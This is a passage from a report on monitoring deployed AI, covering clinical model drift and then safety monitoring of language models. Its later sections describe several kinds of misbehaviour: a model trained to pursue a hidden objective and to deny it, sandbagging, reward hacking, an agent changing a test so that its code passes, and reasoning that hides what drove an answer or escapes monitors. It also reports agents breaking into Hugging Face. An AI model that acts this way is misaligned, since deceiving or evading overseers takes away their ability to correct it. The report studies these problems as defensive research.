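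The tests also flagged changes that did no harm. They detected a difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as a random split for years. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. The tests also correctly detected a shift when the team split a dataset of object photographs by viewing angle, though this shift did not affect the classifier's accuracy. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases.

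Subasri and colleagues applied the same approach to hospital records. Their data covered 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020, and their model predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The team first compared detectors on artificial shifts. The best detector combined the model's outputs with a test called maximum mean discrepancy, which can compare many values at once. They then tried it on real changes and on changes a hospital might plausibly face.

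The detector flagged a shift when the team moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the opposite direction. It also flagged changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. With one of these changes, the model's AUROC for patients with nervous system diseases fell by 0.26, enough to make a good model nearly useless for them. The detector found no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which is used to diagnose heart attacks. It also found none when the team compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier years. It detected a pandemic shift only with the 14-day window, in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and Ontario's first lockdown.

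The team also used the detector to decide when to retrain the model. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or not retraining at all. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 (standard deviation 0.02) over the unchanged model during the pandemic. An improvement is credible, but one this large is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Elsewhere in the paper, the model's AUROC for the main groups of diagnoses ranges from 0.75 to 0.87, and the average gains from training across hospitals are 0.04 to 0.05. A gain of about 0.04 would fit these results much better, so a misplaced decimal point seems likely.

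The best settings may not transfer to other hospitals. Subasri and colleagues tried many alternatives and got the best results by updating the model every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, with a significance level of 0.01 and 1,000 hospital stays per test. They warn that each new task and dataset needs its own settings. Longer training during each update made the model worse, because it overfitted to recent patients and lost what it had learned from earlier ones.

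### Estimating performance from the model's confidence

Distribution tests detect change but do not measure accuracy. If a model produces probabilities, a monitor can estimate its accuracy without waiting for outcomes. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, with an average predicted risk of 30%, and does not flag another 900, with an average predicted risk of 2%. If these risks are right on average, about 30 of the first group and 18 of the second have sepsis. The estimated PPV is 30%, and the estimated sensitivity is 30 out of 48, or 63%. The hospital could calculate both figures the same day, without chart review.

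The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model's calibration, meaning how closely predicted risks match actual risks, and drift can damage calibration. In the hypothetical Worlds A and B, the method would give the same estimate of sensitivity, though the real figure is twice as high in one as in the other. The method also can't be applied directly if the vendor's score isn't a probability. A score of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100 need not mean a 25% risk, so the hospital would first have to use its own outcomes to work out what risk each score corresponds to.

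The emergency department simulation shows how quickly calibration can worsen. Williams and colleagues forecast how many beds the hospital would need each day by adding up the predicted probabilities of admission for all the patients who arrived. The sepsis example uses the same calculation, so the forecast error directly tests the assumption behind it. On the data from 2016 and 2017, the forecast was off by an average of 0.035 beds a day. From 2018 to 2023, without retraining, it was off by an average of 7.42 beds a day, or about 12% of the roughly 62 daily admissions. Errors on individual days were probably larger, because chance alone would put most forecasts several beds out. The average could be as low as 0.035 only if overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

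The AUROC gave much less warning. It was 0.860 in the original data and averaged slightly higher, 0.875, over the six years of the simulation. It declined in the later years, but even its lowest quarterly value, 0.844, was close to the original figure. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can barely change while the forecast gets much worse. If the predicted risk is off by 3.6 percentage points in the same direction for every patient, the ranking stays the same, but the forecast for 208 patients a day is off by about 7.5 beds.

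Retraining the model every quarter or every half-year on all the data collected cut the average error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds and raised the AUROC to about 0.89. The researchers found no difference between the two schedules. But the bed error grew over the years even with retraining, possibly because each new training set still contained everything since 2016 and little of it reflected the latest changes. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19.

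### Cumulative-sum charts

Each of the detectors so far compares one window with a baseline, so a small but lasting decline may never look significant in any single window. The cumulative-sum chart, which Feng and colleagues adapted to allow for treatment effects, adds up the evidence from one period to the next. In its basic form, the monitor starts from zero and each week calculates

new total = old total + this week's error rate − baseline error rate − allowance.

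If the result is negative, the total is reset to zero. The allowance is a margin for changes too small to matter. Suppose the baseline error rate is 5%, the allowance is 1 percentage point and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 5 points. If errors rise to 8%, each week adds 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 points. The total rises to 2, then 4, then 6, so the alarm sounds in the third week.

If the error rate had settled at 6%, the allowance would have cancelled the whole increase, and only chance could have set off the alarm. This example understates the effect of chance. If staff check 100 cases a week, random variation will trigger a false alarm about once every 30 weeks, even when the true error rate stays at 5%. If they check 1,000 cases a week, it will almost never trigger one.

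Calculating error rates requires ground truth, but the same chart can track a model's outputs without it. The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) does this for products whose internal workings a hospital cannot see. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested it on two vendors' tools for reading chest X-rays at two UK National Health Service trusts. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The images stay at each hospital, and the service shares only summary results.

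For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, FAMOS first estimates from the patient's age and sex how likely the tool is to report it. It then adds to a running total when the tool reports the finding and subtracts when it does not. The amount depends on how much more or less likely that result would be if the odds of a positive report had doubled than if the tool were behaving as before. If the expected probability is 10%, a positive report adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. While positives stay at 10%, the total tends to fall. If the odds double, positives rise to about 18%, and the total climbs by an average of 0.03 per scan. When the expected probability is 40%, a positive report adds only 0.36, because it is less surprising. A second chart looks for a halving of the odds. The team simulated 5,000 sequences without drift for each finding and set the alarm limit so that about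 5% of them crossed it.

Across 898 X-rays from the first site, most findings were stable. The charts signalled three changes in one vendor's tool and one in the other's. Some or all of these may be false alarms, because the team ran two charts for every finding of both tools without correcting for the number of charts. The team also had no ground truth and planted no faults, so the study could not measure how often FAMOS would catch a real decline.

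FAMOS also looks for unusual images, and it flagged 78 of the 898. The researchers based their threshold on the 90th percentile of the images' own scores, so it would flag somewhat under a tenth of almost any set of images, whatever their quality. They report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, such as poor positioning, but their breakdown of these problems uses a total of 66 images instead of 78. They also don't report how many of the other images had the same problems, so readers can't tell whether the flags were better than a random selection.

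The third signal was how often human readers accepted the tool's findings. At each site, four readers reviewed 180 X-rays apiece over ten sessions. Agreement was steady at the first site and rose at the second, from a fitted starting value of about 70% to just over 80%. The readers may have become too trusting, or they may have learned that the tool was usually right. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which without ground truth. They could not report the other two signals for the second site because the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted them.

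### A second model as a check

Another way to monitor a closed product is to give the same case to other models and see whether they agree with it. Stanford University's Ensemble Monitoring Model does this for software that looks for bleeding in the brain on scans. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained five models of different designs to do the same task as the commercial product. The share of the five that agree with the product is used as a measure of confidence in its answer. The radiologist sees this measure along with the scan and can take a closer look when agreement is low. The hospital needs only the scans and the product's answers.

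In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, the benefit of warnings about low agreement depended on whether the product reported a bleed. When it did, the gain in accuracy outweighed the false alarms, however common bleeds were. When it did not, the warnings gave modest gains where bleeds were common, but where they were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the gains. For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the product misses two of them. If the five models disagree with the product on one of these two and on 5% of the 980 scans without a bleed, radiologists get 49 false warnings and one correct one.

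Such a check works only if the models make different mistakes. The ensemble's errors tended to come from scans that are also hard for radiologists, such as those with very faint bleeds, and if all six models miss a bleed, they agree and the check doesn't catch the error. The team also found differences in performance by gender, age and race. Monitoring for another disease would require training on a new set of labelled scans, although in this case the gains began to level off after about a quarter of the training data.

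For systems that produce text, the second model is often a language model used as a grader. It receives the user's question, the answer, written criteria and perhaps the documents the answer should be based on, and returns a score or verdict. This makes it possible to check thousands of free-text answers a day. Naveed and colleagues note that when a system searches for documents before it answers, the search and the answer need separate assessment. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a bad answer came from missing documents or from misreading the right ones.

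Graders make mistakes too, and these distort the results in a predictable way. Suppose a grader catches 80% of wrong answers and also fails 5% of correct ones. If the true error rate is 5%, the grader reports 0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 8.75%. If the true rate rises to 8%, it reports 11%. An increase of 3 points therefore looks like one of 2.25 points. Someone who knows the grader's own error rates can correct for this:

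true error rate = (reported rate − 5%) / (80% − 5%).

For a reported rate of 11%, this gives 8%. The two figures for the grader must come from a sample of answers that people have graded, and they hold only while the grader and the type of question stay the same. If an update makes the grader mark 8% of correct answers as wrong instead of 5%, the reported rate rises from 8.75% to 11.6% even though the monitored system has not changed. The deployer should therefore record the grader's version as carefully as the system's, and regularly run the grader on a fixed set of answers with known grades.

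The correction can't fix every fault. A grader that is the same model as the system it checks, or a closely related one, may make the same mistake and pass a wrong answer. If the system starts making a new kind of error that the grader can't recognise, the reported error rate stays low. Only people with access to the right answer can find such errors, so they still need to review a small random sample.

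### Few tests in live use

The controlled tests above used image collections, past records or simulated deployment. They are useful because researchers can plant a shift or look up the eventual outcome, but they do not show whether a monitor would help staff at a working hospital or company. Naveed and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in their November 2026 review. Of their 94 sources, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported an offline or controlled evaluation, and only nine tested the monitoring in live production.

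These numbers are low even though the review favoured practical work. It excluded approaches that practitioners had neither developed nor used and that showed no evidence of real-world deployment, so it leaves out much of the academic research on drift detection. The tools that organisations can buy or install should still be well represented. Tool websites account for 39 of the 94 sources, and vendors have little reason to publish tests in which their products did badly. The evidence is most limited for language models and agents, where it comes mostly from non-academic sources and vendors' own claims.

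## Experiments on opaque decisions and limited access to the model

FAMOS and Stanford's ensemble both monitor a closed product using only its answers, because hospitals rarely get access to anything more. Someone who also has the training data and the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) might catch faults that these methods miss, or might find that nobody can interpret the weights. Researchers have tested both possibilities, often by planting a fault and seeing who finds it.

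### A model with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents that described 52 such biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and not to admit this when asked.

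The finished model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. It also exploited biases that the documents described but that it had never been trained to exploit. The researchers took this as evidence that the model had a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, because separately learned habits would not have extended to new cases.

The four teams had three days and knew nothing about the objective or the training. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had black-box access, meaning it could only send inputs and see outputs, and it did not find the objective.

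The successful teams combined several methods. Some used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, each usually active for one kind of content. A feature for reward model bias that is active while the model writes a recipe is a strong clue. Teams could also search the training data, where the invented documents came close to stating the answer, and they tried prompts designed to push the model out of its usual role. The fourth team could use only the prompts. A team that sees only the model's output, such as a risotto recipe that includes chocolate, has little evidence for choosing among the many possible explanations.

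The result is suggestive, but four teams are very few. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with black-box access. That team lacked the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the game which of them mattered more. Searching the data was probably easier than it would be for a real fault, which may not come from documents that describe it. In a follow-up, the researchers got the model to reveal its objective in its outputs by having it write the user's side of a conversation, though by then they knew what to look for.

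### How much access is enough

A year before this experiment, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need access to more than a model's outputs. They distinguish two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the weights, the internal activity and the gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the vendor's own test results.

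Each kind of access makes different checks possible. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, while a black-box auditor has to use trial and error. With the weights, an auditor can train the model a little further to see whether a behaviour that seemed absent comes back easily. Documentation helps the auditor decide what to test. For instance, a hospital that knew its sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input could test the model on patients who had not yet received antibiotics.

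*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box methods work on any model, carry less risk for the vendor than handing over the weights, and show how the system behaves. Because the model is only one part of a vendor's product, someone who studies the weights alone may learn little about what users receive.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since the second also discusses when stronger access is necessary. That depends largely on what the monitor needs to learn. To learn how often a sepsis alert is wrong, a hospital needs the alerts and the patients' outcomes, and the weights would add almost nothing. Even complete access to the model could not distinguish the hypothetical Worlds A and B, since the model is the same in both. Outputs are a slow and uncertain way to learn why the alert is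 wrong, or how it would handle patients unlike any it has been used on so far. Finding the planted objective was a problem of this second kind.

More access does not guarantee success either. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran its own auditing game with ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability during a test. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others, although some of their methods used the models' internal activity.

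Sometimes even the vendor has lost access to the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses the report by the independent evaluator METR, whose investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody could therefore rerun an episode with one detail changed, which is the most direct way to find out what caused a decision.

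### What a feature attribution computes

For prediction models such as the sepsis alert, the usual answer to opacity is a feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs. The most popular method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The method starts from the average prediction, reveals the patient's inputs to the model one at a time, and records how much the prediction moves at each step. Because the size of each step depends on the order, it averages over all possible orders:

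attribution of an input = average, over all orders, of (prediction just after revealing the input − prediction just before).

Suppose a model predicts the risk of sepsis using only a blood lactate value and whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Its average prediction is 3%. For one patient, it would predict 9% with only the lactate value revealed, 15% with only the antibiotic order revealed, and 31% with both.

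| Order of revealing | Lactate adds | Antibiotic order adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 6 points | 22 points |
| Antibiotics first | 16 points | 12 points |
| Average | 11 points | 17 points |

The two attributions add up to 28 points, the difference between this patient's 31% and the average 3%. With 66 inputs, as in Epic's second sepsis model, there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations of revealed and hidden inputs. A shortcut gives exact attributions for models made of decision trees, but for most other models the software has to estimate them from a sample of these combinations.

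The calculation also requires a definition of "hidden", since most models can't run with an input missing. A common solution is to fill in values from other patients. This can create impossible patients, such as a newborn with an adult's weight, and the attribution then depends partly on the model's outputs for them.

Even an exact attribution describes only the model. The 17 points for the antibiotic order do not mean that antibiotics cause sepsis, or that the model is wrong to use the order. Only someone who knows why doctors order antibiotics would see the number as a sign of a problem. An attribution also does not reveal bad data by itself. After the change of laboratory units described earlier, it would correctly show that the test lowered the score, as it would for a healthy patient.

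### Do explanations help people find faults?

Experiments on this question have mostly had discouraging results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants saw a simple model with its full calculation, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the simple calculation were better at working out what the model would predict, but seeing the calculation also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload, with people paying less attention to an apartment's odd features because they were busy with the model's coefficients.

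In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a tag in the image or a blurred background, and tested whether explanation methods would expose this. The methods did poorly when the user did not already know which signal to look for, especially if it was not a visible object. A tag shows up as a bright patch on a heat map, but blur is everywhere in the image. The methods also sometimes pointed to a signal that the model did not use, so a monitor who relied on them would get false alarms as well as miss faults.

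The most direct evidence from medicine is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), in which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw predictions from a reasonable model, and others from a deliberately biased one that, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Half the predictions came with a heat map of the chest X-ray areas that had influenced the model. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

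| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasonable model | +2.9 points |
| Reasonable model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have alerted clinicians to the model's bias. Yet they recovered only about two of the eleven lost points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the true benefit could be zero or considerably larger. The clinicians also worked on written cases online, and clinicians with more training in reading heat maps might do better.

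A more recent experiment suggests one reason why explanations can backfire. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how far doctors moved from their own first estimate towards a model's advice. Doctors moved 50% of the way on average when they saw only the result, 61% with a SHAP chart, and 73% when the chart came with an explanation in clinical terms. Greater acceptance is useful if the advice is good. But suppose a doctor correctly puts a patient's risk at 10% and a faulty model reports 50%. Moving 50% of the way would raise the doctor's estimate to 30%, and moving 73% of the way would raise it to about 39%. The experiment measured acceptance, so it doesn't show how doctors would have treated plainly wrong advice.

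A vendor's explanation raises a further problem, because the vendor has a stake in what it shows. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a classifier could base its decisions about real people entirely on race while two popular explanation methods attributed those decisions to harmless inputs. The trick exploited the artificial cases that the methods create when they fill in hidden inputs. Even a hospital that doesn't suspect its vendor of doing this can't verify an attribution without access to the model.

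All of these studies concern people or methods that judge explanations of particular models and cases. A monitor could instead average attributions over thousands of patients and compare the averages from month to month. If antibiotic orders accounted for 10% of the movement in scores in January and 30% in June, an engineer would know to look at those orders first. This use depends less on a busy clinician's attention, but like every method that ignores outcomes, it can't show whether the model's predictions are accurate.

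### Written reasoning as evidence

With a language model, a monitor can read the written reasoning instead. One reason to take this text seriously is that the model does a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, so a long problem may require it to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several competing laboratories, therefore called written reasoning an opportunity for safety, but a "fragile" one. The text is useful to a monitor only as long as the model needs to write its reasoning down, or tends to do so anyway.

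Suppose a programming agent is asked to fix a program that fails a test, and it changes the test instead. A monitor that sees only the edited files must work out whether the old test was faulty. Its job is much easier if it can also read the agent's reasoning, and the agent wrote there that fixing the program was too hard and changing the test would be quicker.

OpenAI researchers measured this advantage in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They used three kinds of test. In the first, they changed something in the model's instructions that altered its behaviour, and the monitor had to detect the influence from the reasoning. In the second, it had to identify how the model had reached its answer. In the third, it had to tell whether the result had some property, such as code that cheats a test. The monitor was itself a language model, and *Monitoring Monitorability* scores it by multiplying two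 rates:

score = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases not flagged.

A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and leaves 95% of good ones alone scores 0.76. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. In practical settings, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the advantage of reading the reasoning as potentially large but repeats the concern that further scaling or changes in training could remove it.

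According to OpenAI's report on the July break-in, which Henry quotes, the company's current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The system was not running on those agents at the time. OpenAI estimated its own product's performance after the event, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

### When written reasoning misleads

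Written reasoning can leave out what actually determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so honest reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the mechanical argument for trusting the text is weakest for questions like these, which models can answer without much writing. A remark about changing the test is still good reason to investigate, but the experiment shows why a monitor can't treat the absence of such a remark as evidence that the model left the test alone.

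Training can widen this gap by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that depended on the reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

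The case is useful because nobody designed it to make a point, and because it shows a conflict between using a model's written reasoning for monitoring and using it for training. A developer who finds bad reasoning naturally wants to train it away. But training that targets the text may change the text more than the behaviour, and the monitor then loses its evidence. It is safer to penalise the action and leave the reasoning alone, though rewards for good-looking answers may still affect the reasoning indirectly.

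A third problem arises even without a penalty, because more capable models need to write less down. UK AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, while no earlier model tested had got beyond about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and solving a mathematics problem silently is not the same as planning something harmful silently. Still, the result weakens the argument that a model must write its reasoning down to complete a hard task.

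Vendors have found the same trend in their own models. According to OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Wang and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the stage of development responsible. They found that a model's ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. If pretraining is the cause, careful treatment of the reasoning in later training, such as Google's policy, can keep the written reasoning honest but may not stop models from writing down less of it.

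UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models are better at controlling their written reasoning when told to, something OpenAI had earlier found models surprisingly poor at. It also reports that recent models more often get past monitors that see only their actions. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, finds that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

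Written reasoning still helps monitors catch problems that actions alone do not reveal, and the institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace it. But it is most valuable when the actions look innocent, and in those cases a monitor has no second source to check it against. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in this situation, when the reasoning is the main clue.

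### Reading the model's internal activity

If a model no longer does its work in the text it writes, a monitor can try to follow that work inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. These contain a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but people can't interpret them just by looking at them, so interpretability researchers develop ways to read them.

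The simplest tool is a probe. Engineers collect activations from many examples with and without some behaviour and train a small classifier to tell them apart. The most basic probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results, so running it on every step an agent takes requires very little computation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and reports that its probes can detect the behaviour in real time and at scale. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

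A probe can detect only what its makers trained it to detect. Natural language autoencoders are more open-ended because they describe activations in text, and nobody has to decide in advance what that text should be about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the language model under study. The first learns to turn an activation into a short text. The second receives only that text and learns to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, which is possible only if the text carries much of the information in the activation.

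Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The texts showed cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test although its output did not mention this, and the researchers checked these cases with independent methods. They also ran an auditing game like the one Anthropic had set its four teams, this time with AI agents that had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the new tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data. The original game could not separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. This result suggests that access to the internal activity can be enough by itself to find a fault, at least a planted one.

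However, the texts are not direct records of the model's thinking. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or even readable statements, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation may be broadly right and still include a false detail that readers cannot detect from its fluent prose. Checking an explanation is harder than checking a sepsis alert, because no later event shows what a model was computing at a given moment. Researchers must instead plant a known fault, or change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

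These tools have nevertheless moved from research into use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has turned from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work to safety work that can bring benefits within about 18 months. One reason is the concern that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models do more of their work internally. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made.

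According to Lindsey, these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor for rare behaviour needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose one agent action in 100,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million actions, it would catch about ten harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If the vendor let the probe block every action it flagged, the probe would interrupt about 100 legitimate tasks for each harmful action it stopped. The probe would still be valuable as a first filter, because it would leave only about 1,010 of the million actions for a slower monitor or a person to review.

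The vendor is also usually the only party that can run such a filter. A hospital that uses a language model over the internet receives text, while the activations stay on the vendor's computers. Deployers can run probes on models whose weights are public, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for several of these. But a deployer of a closed model has to rely on what the vendor's monitor reports.

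## Prediction models followed through years of use

Health systems that use a closed prediction model usually can't look inside it, but they can compare its old scores with what later happened to patients. Several years of such records can show whether the model's performance has declined and sometimes suggest why. The public record is unusually full for two models, a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses nationwide and Epic's sepsis model.

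### A risk score for five million veterans

The VA's Care Assessment Needs score ranks veterans in primary care by their risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. The VA uses it to decide which patients need closer attention and to report on the quality of care. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) analysed 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans. The study took one score per veteran each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked for hospital admissions and deaths up to the following March. Veterans in the top tenth of scores counted as high-risk.

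Over this period, the PPV of a high-risk flag fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Staff had to look at about 5.5 flagged veterans in 2016, and seven by 2020, to find one who would enter hospital or die within 90 days. The researchers estimated that the decline added 18,288 false positives, compared with roughly 456,000 in the first year. They found no significant change between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and linked the later decline to the COVID-19 pandemic.

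The VA introduced this version of the model only in January 2019, so the team reconstructed the scores by applying that version's original formula to every year's records. They also scored veterans who were in hospital at the time, whom the live system skips. The scores therefore don't exactly match what staff saw. But the formula stayed the same throughout, so an unrecorded update can't explain the decline.

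### Rarer events or a worse ranking?

Kolla and colleagues name rarer events and shifting inputs as possible causes of the fall in PPV, but they do not calculate how much of it each one explains. The calculation below is this report's own and uses only numbers from their published table of true and false positives. Because of rounding, some results differ from theirs by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

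| Scores from December | Veterans with an event | Veterans flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 9.99% | 48.4% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 10.00% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 9.99% | 47.3% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 9.99% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 9.99% | 47.8% | 14.2% |

The flagged share barely moves because the VA's threshold is a rank: a tenth of veterans are always in the top tenth. PPV depends on this share, the sensitivity and the event rate:

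PPV = sensitivity × event rate / share flagged.

If the model had kept its 2016 sensitivity of 48.4% and only the event rate had changed, its PPV in 2020 would have been 48.4% × 2.97% / 9.99%, or 14.4%. The actual PPV was 14.2%, so rarer events alone account for about 3.8 of the 4 points lost, and a slightly worse ranking of patients accounts for the rest. The effect is clearer in 2019, when the model found a larger share of the real cases than in any other year but its PPV still fell by almost 3 points.

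The team's experiment fits this explanation. They identified 19 inputs that had shifted markedly, such as office visits, telehealth use and some blood results. When they retrained the model on the 2016 data without the inputs they suspected of causing drift, its performance declined just as much. Removing inputs should make little difference if the cause is that fewer veterans enter hospital or die.

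Why events became rarer is less clear. The timing of the pandemic doesn't fit the decline well. The largest drop, from 3.89% to 3.13%, came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, and the 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only the last few weeks. Even if events had halved in the final three weeks, the total would have fallen by about 12%, but it fell by 20%. The researchers compared three periods, none of which isolates this drop. They mention better data and new diagnostic criteria among the things that can change an event rate, but their data can't show whether either did so here.

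Another possibility is that staff used the score to prevent some of the events it predicted. In that case, events should have fallen mainly among flagged veterans, but between 2016 and 2020 they fell by 22% in that group and 21% among other veterans. Prevention through the flags therefore probably explains little of the decline.

### Choosing a remedy

A new model would probably not restore the PPV to 18.2%, though a manager who saw only the falling PPV might order one. With events at their 2020 level, a model that flags a tenth of veterans would need a sensitivity of 61% to reach that PPV, so it would have to be much better than the model the VA had in 2016.

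*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* covers intensive care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. It distinguishes level drift, which recalibration can correct, from structural drift, in which the relative importance of the inputs changes and the model needs retraining. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient factors and death, 15 differed significantly between earlier and later years. Because these changes partly cancelled out, a model tested on later patients still ranked them well by risk, and its main error was predicting too many deaths. A monitor that tracked each factor separately would have suggested a much larger decline in performance than actually occurred.

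The VA's model looks like a case of level drift. Its AUROC stayed stable, and its average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, though the real rate had fallen to 3.0%. Kolla and colleagues found poor calibration in the highest-risk groups, where a general overestimate would be easiest to see. If every prediction is a quarter too high, the error is 8 percentage points for a true risk of 32% but only 0.2 points for a true risk of 0.8%.

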